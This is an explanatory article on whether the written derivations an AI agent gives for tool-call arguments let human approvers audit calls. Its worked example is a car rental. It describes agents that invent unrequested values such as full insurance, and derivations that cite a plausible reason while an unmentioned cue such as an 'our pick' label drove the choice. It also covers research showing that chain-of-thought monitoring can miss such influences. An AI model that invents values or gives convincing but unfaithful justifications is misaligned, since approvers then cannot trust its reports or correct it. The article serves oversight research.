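# Reasoning traces that derive tool-call arguments, and whether people can audit them before approving the call

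## Tool calls, their arguments and the reasoning shown for them

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that its text can start a search, a payment or a booking. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function. A tool call consists of the function's name and its arguments, the named values the function needs, such as a date, a recipient or an item number. Many systems also have the model write a derivation, which explains which text it took each value from and how. Some systems show the derivation to an approver, a person who must allow or refuse the call before anything runs.

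In *Judges Follow the Reference*, a study of automatic checks on tool calls, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) count wrong argument values among the most common errors agents make in their calls. These errors are hard to spot because a call with the wrong date looks just like a call with the right one. A derivation is supposed to help, but the question is whether an approver can rely on it.

### How a model makes a call

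A developer first describes each tool to the model. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The schema lists the arguments and their types, and can also list the allowed values and a default to use when no value is specified. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that these definitions go into the system message, a block of instructions for the model. The model therefore reads the schema as text, along with the conversation.

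OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model returns a call, with the arguments in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. The application's own code runs the function and then sends the output back to the model. The model either answers the user or makes another call, and this can repeat many times. By the second or third call, the model can take an argument's value from the user's message, the schema, its earlier calls or their outputs.

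A person can approve a tool call after the model returns it and before the application runs it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. With server tools, the developer normally receives the results without handling the execution, so the developer's code does not always have a chance to ask for approval first.

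Both companies offer a strict mode, which makes calls conform to the schema. Strict mode rules out a missing date, or a word where a number belongs, but a wrong date in the right format passes. OpenAI also requires developers who use strict mode to mark every argument as required. To make an argument optional in practice, the developer has to allow the empty value "null" for it. Otherwise the model must fill it in, even if nothing in the conversation settles what the value should be. The same guide advises developers not to make the model fill in what the application already knows. For example, an application that holds the order number should pass it to the refund function in code, so that the model doesn't have to derive it.

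### A car rental

On Wednesday 4 March 2026 a user writes: "Rent the cheapest automatic from 13 March until the Monday after, collect in Lisbon, drop it in Porto." The agent has two tools. The first, search_cars, takes only a city. The agent calls it with "Lisbon" and gets back forty cars, each with an ID, a gearbox type and a daily rate written as a bare number, in no order of price. Far down the list is K-204, an automatic, with the lowest rate of any automatic there. The agent then proposes a call to the second tool:

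```
book_car(vehicle_id="K-204", pick_up_date="2026-03-13",
         return_date="2026-03-16", drop_off_city="Porto",
         currency="EUR", insurance="full")
```

The schema for book_car sets the date format and gives "EUR" as the default currency. Insurance can be "none", "basic" or "full" and has no default. The schema has no argument for the pick-up city because each car belongs to one depot. The model writes one line of derivation per argument along with the call.

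| Argument | Derivation | Derivation path |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle_id = "K-204" | The search result lists K-204 as the automatic with the lowest daily rate. | history-only |
| pick_up_date = "2026-03-13" | The user wrote "from 13 March"; the tool takes year-month-day. | format |
| return_date = "2026-03-16" | 13 March 2026 is a Friday, so "the Monday after" is 16 March. | no-source |
| drop_off_city = "Porto" | The user wrote "drop it in Porto". | visible |
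| currency = "EUR" | The user named no currency, so the schema's default applies. | default |
| insurance = "full" | The user wants a worry-free trip. | no-source |

Five of these lines point to a source span, meaning a particular piece of the conversation, an earlier tool result or the schema. The insurance line points to no source, and the user did not mention worry or insurance. But the line is short and sensible, so an approver reading the list at normal speed could easily mistake it for another sourced line.

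### How a value can reach a call

The right-hand column uses a classification from Ma and colleagues. They describe how a value *v* is derived using a source *e* and a transformation *t*, so that *t*(*e*) = *v*. The source is a span of the history or a field of the schema. The transformation copies the source, reformats it or infers something new from it. To classify values in bulk, Ma and colleagues apply text-matching rules in a fixed order and assign each value the derivation path of the first rule it matches.

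They devised the paths to study judges, which are models that score whether a proposed argument value is correct. A judge often receives a shortened history, which matters for the first two paths. In their tests on multi-step tasks, the judge received only the last few steps, with each tool result cut to its first 1,000 characters.

A value is *visible* if it appears word for word in the part of the dialogue that the judge sees, which covers the user's messages, the earlier calls shown and the surviving parts of their results. For example, "Porto" is visible. Text in the schema does not count.

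A value is *history-only* if it appears in the full history but outside the visible part. K-204 is history-only because it appears too far down the search result. Ma and colleagues give a similar example of a rental car collected at Perth Airport, where the search result ran to 8,560 characters and the vehicle ID first appeared at character 2,946. For a human approver, the visible part ends where the approval screen stops showing text.

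The *format* path covers values that match the history after one change of form, such as a date, number or true-or-false value written in a different way. The user's "13 March" matches "2026-03-13" only if the program fills in the missing year from the date of the message. A stricter program would put the pick-up date on the no-source path.

A value is on the *default* path if it equals the schema's default or a "don't care" value that the argument's description lists for users without a preference. "EUR" is on this path because the user didn't mention a currency and the search result had only numbers, with no currency.

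All remaining values are *no-source*. This label helps an approver least because the matching rules give it to both sound inferences and inventions. The return date is no-source because "2026-03-16" appears nowhere, in any notation, but anyone could work it out from the user's message and a calendar. The insurance value is also no-source, but it is invented, since the message fits "none" and "basic" equally well.

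The companies that build the models know about this kind of invention. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York and degrees Fahrenheit. The guide describes Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, as much more likely to notice that information is missing and ask for it, and Claude Sonnet as more likely to guess. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its small Haiku models.

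A path also doesn't show whether a value is correct, because wrong values have paths too. Ma and colleagues judge correctness by the benchmark's gold call, the call its makers recorded as right. If the agent had written drop_off_city="Lisbon", that value would have been visible, since the user did write "Lisbon", but the car would have gone back to the wrong city.

The rules can also find a match that has nothing to do with the value's origin. If the first car in the search result had carried the note "fuel policy: full to full", insurance="full" would have counted as visible. The same would have happened if the agent had requested a price quote with insurance="full" before booking. Earlier calls on display count as dialogue, so the value would have been visible in the booking call even though the agent had invented it. These errors are acceptable in a tool for sorting thousands of benchmark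 items, and Ma and colleagues used it to show that judges accept correct values less often when nothing in the judges' input states them. For a single call, though, finding the same text earlier is weak evidence that the value came from there.

### How the reasoning reaches a person

The derivation lines in the table could reach the approver in several ways that look alike on a screen but differ in whether the lines could have affected the value. A language model produces its output piece by piece and computes each piece from the text before it, so the lines could have influenced "full" only if the model wrote them before "full".

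In the simplest arrangement, the model writes its six lines as free text in an ordinary message and then writes the call. The sentence about a worry-free trip is already in the model's input when it writes the insurance argument, so that sentence could have influenced the value.

A developer can instead add a reasoning field to the schema, which makes the explanation one of the call's arguments. If the model fills in this field first, the reasoning precedes the other arguments, just as free text before the call does. But if the model writes insurance="full" and then a field with the reason for it, the value is already set when the model writes the reason. An approval screen that rearranges the fields for easier reading hides this order from the approver.

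Some models reason at length in text that the user never sees, and the provider shows a summary instead. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, a 2025 walkthrough for developers, demonstrates this with the reasoning model o4-mini. The hidden text comes before the call and could have influenced the arguments. The summary restates that text for the reader, but it may leave out the sentence that mattered or be missing altogether. In the walkthrough's longest run, the model made 18 tool calls to look up Olympic host cities and news about them, and 17 came with an empty summary. That run used a low reasoning setting and an older model, so the proportion should not be applied to current products. It does show that a system can have reasoning behind a call without a summary to show the user.

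Hidden reasoning can also affect later tool calls. OpenAI tells developers to send a reasoning model's earlier reasoning back to it with the tool results. If the model noted while searching for cars that full cover is usually wise abroad, that note could therefore still influence how it fills in the booking.

Last, the approver can ask for an explanation once the call is on the screen, such as why the agent chose full insurance. The model then reads the conversation, including its finished call, and writes an answer consistent with that call. This explanation cannot have influenced the value, and it can affect only a later attempt, if the approver refuses and the agent tries again.

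Reasoning that appears before a tool call may have influenced the call, but the order does not prove that it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, treats a stated rationale as the agent's report about itself. It ranks such reports as the weakest kind of record, below links that the surrounding software logs and links that someone works out afterwards. The survey notes that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

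### Three questions for the approver

An approver looking at the booking may want to know whether a value is right, meaning it is what the user needs. Researchers with a benchmark can compare the value with the gold call, but an approver has none and must rely on what they know of the user, who may be the approver.

A narrower question is whether the value is supported, meaning that it follows from the source span the derivation cites for it, regardless of why the model chose it. Wang and colleagues note that a reader can settle questions of support by reading the two side by side, without needing to know anything about the agent.

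The approver may also want to know whether the derivation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually determined the value. According to the survey, this is a claim about what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different or absent, so testing it generally means changing or removing that cause and running the agent again.

For the return date, all three answers may well be yes, but the vehicle ID is more complicated. Suppose the search result labels K-204 "our pick", and the model chose it because of that label. K-204 is still the cheapest automatic, so the value is correct and the line about the lowest daily rate supports it. The derivation is still unfaithful, and on a day when a more expensive car has the label, the same agent may book that car and write the same line about the lowest rate.

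By contrast, the schema's default supports "EUR" as the currency and may be why the model wrote it, but the value is wrong if the user's employer pays only invoices issued in pounds.

The insurance line has no support, but its value may still be right, because this user may always take full cover. The derivation may even be faithful, if the model did guess that the user wanted a worry-free trip and chose full cover for that reason. But the approver would see the same line if the model wrote "full" for every rental and produced the sentence about worry to go with it.

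## What a derivation would have to be for an approver to rely on it

If a model writes "full" for every rental, its sentence about a worry-free trip has no effect on the value. Whether that should trouble the approver depends on whether they want the derivation to show how the model arrived at the value or to give a reason to accept it. Researchers disagree about which of the two people need.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

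Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

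An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would decide better by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system produced its output. An approver could likewise do well by trusting convincing derivations that don't reflect how the model chose the arguments.

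In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this worry to chain-of-thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer. They call a chain faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the chain discloses all the relevant causes of the answer. A step is irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. The chain need not record every internal operation.

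Barez and colleagues doubt that chains meet these conditions because of how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, work. Many components process the input in parallel, but a sequence of sentences can present only one route through that activity. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall a memorised fact, run a calculation and match similar problems all at once. They cite a test in which deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning left the answer at 12. They concede that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models.

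Zaman and Srivastava dispute this demand for completeness in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a chain that leaves out an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any linear account has to compress a distributed computation. They examined chains that one common test marks as unfaithful for omitting a planted hint, and found that many were faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for a graded standard, under which an explanation could be faithful enough for one task or one kind of input. An omission matters to an approver only if the missing information would have changed their decision, as a mention of the "our pick" label might have.

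"Faithful" is also used more loosely in work on agents. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reasoning step as unfaithful when the evidence available to the agent does not support it well enough.

### The case for a checkable justification

There is a serious argument that approvers don't need a derivation to be faithful at all. Someone approving a single booking wants to know whether it is right. If the user wrote "drop it in Porto", then Porto is the right city whether the model read that sentence, guessed, or writes "Porto" for every trip. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out their reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still be good.

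In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that explanations help people decide with an AI's advice only to the extent that they let people verify it. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports that a way out exists but gives no explanation, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall without knowing how the system found it. Checking takes time proportional to the path's length, whereas finding the path may require searching the whole maze. The person can benefit even from a system that errs more often than they do, because they can quickly spot and discard its errors.

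Fok and Weld proposed this theory to explain conflicting results from user studies. Among the studies they reviewed, only explanations that allowed verification clearly helped a person and an AI system do better together than either did alone. However, they classified the studies after the results were known, so the pattern fits the theory but isn't an independent test of it.

Research on citations makes a similar distinction. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers, and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found that about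 one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The set-ups differ, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. On Fok and Weld's view, an unfaithful citation does not harm a reader who is checking one statement, as long as the document supports that statement.

### The booking, argument by argument

The drop-off city in the rental example suits this view best. The approver finds "drop it in Porto" in the message, sees that the user names no other place for the return, and can accept the value. This assumes that the drop-off city is the user's decision and that nothing later overrides the quoted words. If the user had added "actually, make it Faro" two messages later, the value would be wrong even though the quotation was genuine.

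The return date takes slightly more work to check, but the derivation is useful because it gives the connecting fact, the weekday of 13 March, which the approver can look up.

No such fact connects the user's message to full insurance. Even if the user had asked for a worry-free trip, "basic" might have been enough. When several values fit a source, quoting it accurately doesn't determine which one to choose. It is useful that the approver can see that the line doesn't justify the value and ask the user. But Fok and Weld point out that when advice is right for the wrong reason, the person may reject a correct answer, and even if they don't, they have to work the problem out themselves.

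The share of unsupported-looking values that are correct varies with the data. In FinTrace, a set of calls for financial queries, Ma and colleagues found that 45% of no-source values were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible values. These figures don't measure an agent's error rate, because half the calls in the set were made by taking a correct call and changing one argument by rule. An approver who accepted every no-source value in this set would still have let through many errors, while refusing them all would have blocked many correct values.

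The cited default for the currency is real, but it is no evidence of what this user wants. Defaults are not especially unreliable as a group. In FC-RewardBench, a set of single-turn requests, Ma and colleagues found that 77% of default values were correct, against 75% of visible ones. The line still helps an approver who knows that the employer pays only in pounds, because it shows that nobody chose the currency.

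The vehicle ID is harder to check than its short derivation suggests. The approver can confirm from the K-204 entry that the car is an automatic and that its rate is quoted correctly, but needs the other thirty-nine entries to check that it is the cheapest automatic. Fok and Weld discuss the same difficulty in a variant of their maze with three exits, where the AI system names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They conjecture that this would not help, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two exits. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. The equivalent for the booking is a list of every automatic with its rate.

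A true derivation can also mislead by leaving out text. Suppose the search results had included a fee for returning a car in another city. K-204 costs 30 a day plus a 90 fee, and another automatic costs 40 a day with no fee. For the three days from Friday to Monday, K-204 comes to 180 and the other car to 120. A derivation that quotes only the daily rates would be accurate but would lead the approver to the more expensive car. Ma and colleagues point out that snippets picked because they contain the proposed value will match any value, right or wrong. An approver also needs to see the text that could count against the value.

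The case for checkable justifications is weakest when approvers start to treat past approvals as evidence about later calls. After ten well-supported bookings, an approver may stop reading closely or let the agent book by itself. Ten correct bookings are some evidence that the next will be correct in similar conditions. But an agent that follows the "our pick" label could have passed all ten checks, and the approver has to know what determined its earlier choices to predict the next one. Wang and colleagues make the general point that agent runs can work differently and still leave the same record of what supports what.

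Fok and Weld accept this limit. They rank verifiability above faithfulness for a single isolated decision, but grant that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI system better over time. Barez and colleagues make the same point when they object to settling for useful but unfaithful explanations, which could hide systematic errors that appear only in the actual computation.

### Two routes from the context to the value

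For decisions about later calls, it matters whether the derivation helped produce the value. Let *x* be the context, meaning everything the model reads before it starts the derivation, *r* the derivation, and *v* the value. The context can influence the value through the derivation (*x* → *r* → *v*). It can also influence the value directly (*x* → *v*), because the user's message, the search results and the schema are still in the model's input when it writes the value. Both routes can operate in the same call.

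Some developers treat the order of writing as enough to establish the first route. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add a "think" field to each tool so that the model writes its reasoning along with the arguments. They describe the process with an equation that, in the notation above, reads:

*P*(*r*, *v* | *x*) = *P*(*r* | *x*) · *P*(*v* | *x*, *r*)

The left side is the probability that the model writes this derivation and this value, given the context. Wei and colleagues conclude that the arrangement "ensures reasoning precedes and informs parameter values". The equation doesn't support that conclusion, because it is the chain rule of probability and holds for any two variables. If the derivation has no influence on the value, *P*(*v* | *x*, *r*) equals *P*(*v* | *x*) and the equation still holds. We could also write the right side as *P*(*v* | *x*)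 · *P*(*r* | *x*, *v*), with the value first. Putting the reasoning first allows it to influence the value, but the equation doesn't show that it does.

Suppose two models handle the same booking. Each has a 0.80 probability of writing the line "The user wrote 'drop it in Porto'" and, after that line, a 0.90 probability of writing the value "Porto". For both models, the probability of writing the line and then the value is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A researcher then changes the line to "The user wrote 'drop it in Lisbon'", leaves the user's message unchanged, and has each model fill in the city.

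| Probability of "Porto" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| After the original line | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the altered line | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.85 |

Model A's value doesn't depend on what the line says about the city, while model B's depends on it heavily. An approver who sees only the original line and the value can't tell the two models apart. That requires an experiment in which someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the value changes.

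Model A's derivation may be faithful despite the zero. The model may have copied "Porto" straight from the user's message, which the line names as the source. The derivation would then be accurate, even though the value would have been the same without it. To test this, the researcher would have to change the city in the user's message. Or model A may have used the line in the ordinary run and fallen back on the message once the line was wrong. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy, in which one internal route takes over when another fails.

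Model B isn't the safer agent either, because it follows the derivation even when it contradicts the user's own words, so a mistake in the derivation becomes a mistake in the booking. Its advantage is that the derivation an approver reads affects the value. But the derivation might not mention everything else that affected it. Barez and colleagues call reasoning causal if changing it would change the answer, but they don't treat causal reasoning as necessarily faithful, because it can still leave out other influences.

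If the added field improved accuracy, that would not show that the content of the reasoning matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The filler gave the models more computation, although it contained no reasoning.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The value must depend on written text only when the model cannot work it out without writing. A transformer produces each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, and within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it out and read it back in on the next pass. A long enough chain of steps, each needing the one before, must therefore go through the text.

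*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of basic operations the model can carry out between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the bounds are 4,490 operations for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, each at its maximum input length. The true depth may be lower, and a model may not have learned to use all of it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure and finds that it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years.

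The booking needs very little of this depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat taking the smaller of two numbers as one operation, and a network can compare many pairs at once, so it can find the lowest of forty daily rates in six rounds. Excluding the manual cars adds a few operations. Copying "Porto" needs even less depth. A real model may compare prices more accurately when it writes them out, but limited depth does not force it to write them.

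This suggests that the tool-call arguments easiest to check against their source, such as a copied city, are also the least likely to depend on their derivation, because the model can fill them in without it. The model is more likely to need written reasoning to compute a value that takes many dependent steps, such as the closing balance of a long account in which each charge depends on the balance before it. An approver would also need the most time to check such a value. The depth calculations do not test these inferences.

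Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text can omit something that influenced the result. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose thyroid patients. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when made to answer immediately. They then removed one fact about the patient from the prompt and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. If the rate fell from 50% to 40%, for example, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The written reasoning almost never used the patient's sex or the entry "query on thyroxine", but in cases where removing the fact had a clear effect, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average and the thyroxine entry at least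 24%.

Bürger and colleagues also traced how the fact influenced the answer. They took reasoning the model wrote without the fact, kept it fixed, and added the fact to the prompt just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had gone through the reasoning, where the fact changed what the model wrote without appearing as a reason. The experiments covered harmless prediction tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in large commercial agents. If a booking agent works the same way, the "our pick" label could tilt even a written comparison of forty cars that the agent needs, and the approver would find no mention of the label in it.

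## Benchmark results for models that derive arguments before calling

Several research groups have tried to get models to write better derivations by changing the schema, the prompt or the training. They mostly measured whether the calls became more accurate. More accurate calls leave an approver with fewer mistakes to catch, but measuring accuracy doesn't show whether the derivations help anyone find the mistakes that remain. Most of the models tested date from 2024, so the gains may differ in size on current systems.

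### A reasoning field for each complex argument

Wei and colleagues add a "think" field to each tool's schema, where the model reasons about the whole call. They also give every complex argument its own think field, next to the field for its value. A filter removes all the think fields before the function runs, so the function receives the same kind of input as it would without them. An approver sees the reasoning only if the application displays the call before filtering it.

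A score determines which arguments get their own field:

*ψ*(*p*) = *σ*(*α*₁ · dep(*p*) + *α*₂ · type(*p*) + *α*₃ · constraint(*p*))

For an argument *p*, "dep" measures how much it depends on other arguments, "type" measures how complex its data type is, and "constraint" measures how strict its validation rules are. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The function *σ* is presumably the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Arguments that score above 0.6 get a field. Wei and colleagues don't report the weights *α*.

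Suppose all three weights are 1. In the car rental, the return date has to follow the pick-up date and fit a fixed format, so it might get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The total is 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79 and a think field. Insurance doesn't depend on another argument and takes one of three listed words, so it might get 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.57 and no field. The score depends on the schema, not the conversation, in which the user never mentioned insurance. The approver could therefore see a careful explanation of the date but nothing specific about the insurance value, which the model made up.

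Wei and colleagues also tune the wording around the think fields. A second model repeatedly rewrites the field descriptions to get more arguments right. A separate procedure rewrites the tool descriptions to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from the target. One of its three terms is 1 minus the similarity between the model's reasoning and the annotators' reasoning, and the other two also reward closeness to the annotated text. The procedure therefore favours derivations that resemble the annotators' reasoning, whether or not the model chose its values that way.

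The evaluation used ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services, with at most ten tool calls per task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 57.5% of tasks on average without the think fields and 59.2% with them. The other six models gained between 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. Models without the fields already wrote free-form reasoning between calls, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from that reasoning.

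A second test produced a much larger difference. GPT-4o compared the arguments from the two methods on 1,000 cases per model, without assessing the reasoning. Averaged over the seven models, it chose the arguments written with think fields in 69.6% of cases and the standard ones in 18.2%, with the rest tied. One of its criteria was completeness, which could favour an invented value, since a booking with insurance="full" looks more complete than one that leaves insurance out. Wei and colleagues report 38% fewer omissions but don't count invented values. They also mention a score for the coherence of the reasoning, but give no results for it.

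### Prescribed steps

Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, put the steps into the prompt instead. Their template has seven:

1. Identify the functions that fit the request.
2. Pick the ones to use.
3. Read their documentation.
4. Go through the arguments, noting their types and which are optional.
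5. Extract the values from the request and convert them where necessary.
6. Draft the call.
7. Check the draft against the documentation and the request.

They compared the template against no reasoning and against a plain instruction to think step by step, using single-turn requests from two benchmarks, Nexus and the second version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv2). Each cell below gives the BFCLv2 score, then the Nexus score, in per cent.

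| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 / 45.4 | 78.7 / 44.9 | 80.8 / 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 / 30.1 | 66.7 / 30.1 | 69.7 / 33.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.3 / 38.6 | 62.3 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.6 / 9.1 | 48.9 / 22.3 | 46.9 / 20.8 |

The template did better than free reasoning for most models, but both kinds of reasoning lowered the BFCLv2 scores of Qwen-2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. Dang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training on direct function calls interferes, and they found that Mistral had trouble following the template's format.

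The overall BFCLv2 score also combines two skills: filling in a call correctly and recognising whether a tool applies. Dang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in its built-in function-calling mode, where the template raised its score for recognising whether a tool applies from 67.3% to 84.8%. Its score for filling in calls rose from 84.9% to 87.7% on synthetic requests but fell from 69.8% to 66.5% on real users' requests. Llama-3.1-8B also got better at recognising when a tool applies and slightly worse on both sets of calls. For these models, most of the improvement over no reasoning came from knowing when to call a tool, so it is little evidence of better arguments.

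In the built-in mode, GPT-4o read the template but didn't write out the steps. Its overall score still rose from 74.8% to 80.3%, close to the 80.8% it reached when it wrote them out. The instructions can evidently improve a model's calls even when the model writes no steps for an approver to read, so a higher score with written steps doesn't show that writing them caused the improvement.

Dang and colleagues then trained four open models on 10,830 examples with derivations that follow the template. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote these derivations from a prompt that contained the correct call and an instruction to "pretend that you do not know the ground truth information". A derivation stayed in the set if a model given it could produce the correct call or an acceptable alternative. On average, the trained models scored about one point higher on BFCLv2 than models trained on free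 reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasons in these training examples to fit values that were already set. A model trained on them writes its reasons before the call, but it has learned from examples of good reasoning toward a known answer, and it may well write equally orderly reasons for a wrong value.

Prescribed steps may not make better training material than free reasoning. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on two sets of reasoning for the same requests. GPT-4o wrote one set following prescribed strategies, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the other freely. Training on GPT-4o's set left the model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard unchanged at 76.9%, while training on QwQ-32B's set raised it to 78.7%. Since different models wrote the two sets, which model wrote the reasoning may matter more than its format.

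Hao and colleagues also noticed that training for good reasoning can compete with training for correct calls. In their refined data, the reasoning averaged 351 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the call only 31. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so the reasoning gets about 92% of the weight. They weighted the two parts separately and retrained the model on its own filtered output. Together, these changes raised the score from 81.9% to 83.7%.

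### Rewards for the derivation itself

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the derivation as well as the call, so that the model learns to write derivations that support the call. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a request and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One part of the score requires the right format and a call identical to the gold call, and two other parts concern the derivation.

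The Specification–Modification–Value reward applies to calls that match the gold call. Beforehand, a language model that has seen the gold call writes two short notes for each argument. The specification is a format requirement copied from the schema, and the modification says how the user's words change into the final value. The reward for an argument *p* is:

*r*(*p*) = ⅓ · (*r*_spec(*p*) + *r*_mod(*p*) + *r*_val(*p*))

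The first two terms measure how similar the derivation is in meaning to each note, and are 0 if the similarity is below a threshold. The last term is 1 if the call contains the argument.

For example, the pick-up date has the derivation "The user wrote 'from 13 March'; the tool takes year-month-day." Suppose the specification is "date format YYYY-MM-DD" and the modification is "change 13 March to 2026-03-13". If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the reward is (0.8 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.8. If the derivation had less detail about the conversion and the second similarity were 0.4, that term would be below the threshold and count as 0, so the reward would be (0.8 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.6.

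Neither "Porto" nor the insurance value needs a special format or conversion, so both similarity terms are 0 for each, whatever the derivation contains. The instructions for writing the notes cover units, dates, percentages, place names and precision, but not why one listed option is better than another. If "full" matched the gold call, the sentence about a worry-free trip would not lower the model's reward.

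The other reward measures effectiveness, meaning whether the derivation helps a second model, called the student, to make the correct call:

*R*_cer = *v*(*R* | *Q*, *T*) − *v*_base(*Q*, *T*)

*Q* is the request, *T* the set of tools and *R* the derivation. The first term is the student's success rate with the derivation, and the second is its success rate without it. If the student books the right car in four of five attempts with the derivation and two of five without it, the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

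Cheng and colleagues report accuracy and average effectiveness for several ways of training Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. ToolRL is an earlier method that rewards the format and correctness of calls. ACEBench is a second benchmark of tool use.

| Training of Llama3.2-3B | Accuracy on BFCL (%) | Effectiveness on BFCL | Effectiveness on ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.6 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
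| Imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning | 56.4 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| Reward for exact calls only | 64.3 | −0.12 | −0.39 |
| ToolRL | 66.3 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| R2IF | 72.2 | 0.05 | −0.28 |

R2IF had the highest accuracy, and both derivation rewards contributed to it. Accuracy on BFCL fell to 68.4% without the effectiveness reward and to 69.3% without the Specification–Modification–Value reward. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, removing either reward lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

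R2IF's effectiveness of 0.05 means that its derivations raised the student's success rate by five percentage points on average. The other methods' derivations lowered it, but a gain was to be expected from R2IF because it was trained on this measure. Part of the average also comes from requests where the right response is to make no call. Effectiveness was 0.14 on those requests, compared with 0.07 for calls on real users' requests and −0.05 for calls on synthetic ones. On ACEBench, even R2IF's derivations made the student fail more often. The results also depend on the choice of student. Cheng and colleagues first tried two small Qwen models, but these nearly always declined to make a call, so no derivation could have helped them much.

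The results show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a derivation. Qwen2.5-3B reached 56.7% on BFCL when trained only to make exact calls and 57.7% when trained with R2IF. But the average effectiveness of its derivations was −0.22 with exact-call training and 0.02 with R2IF. The negative score means that the derivations tended to mislead another model.

### Why neither reward shows what determined the call

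Suppose again that the agent picks K-204 because the search result labels it "our pick", but writes that K-204 has the lowest rate of any automatic. A student that reads this explanation will probably book K-204, so the effectiveness reward is high. An annotator who knows the gold call would probably give the same reason, so a reward for similarity to annotated reasoning would also be high. Neither reward would reveal the label's influence, and training on them would encourage the agent to keep giving the same explanation.

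The effectiveness reward measures whether the derivation influences the student, but the approver wants to know whether it influenced the agent that wrote it. A derivation may also help the student just by stating the value. For example, the student can copy the ID from "The vehicle ID should be K-204", even though that sentence gives no reason for the choice.

Cheng and colleagues had eight people rate the derivations on five tasks each. R2IF averaged 4.8 for faithfulness, against 2.3 to 2.8 for the alternatives. But readers can't tell from the text whether a derivation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, so the ratings are better evidence that people found R2IF's derivations convincing than that they were faithful. The raters weren't asked to find wrong tool-call arguments.

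### Invented tools and invented values

Requiring a model to give reasons might keep it from filling in the insurance argument when it has no reason to. Two studies compared how often models with and without reasoning make things up.

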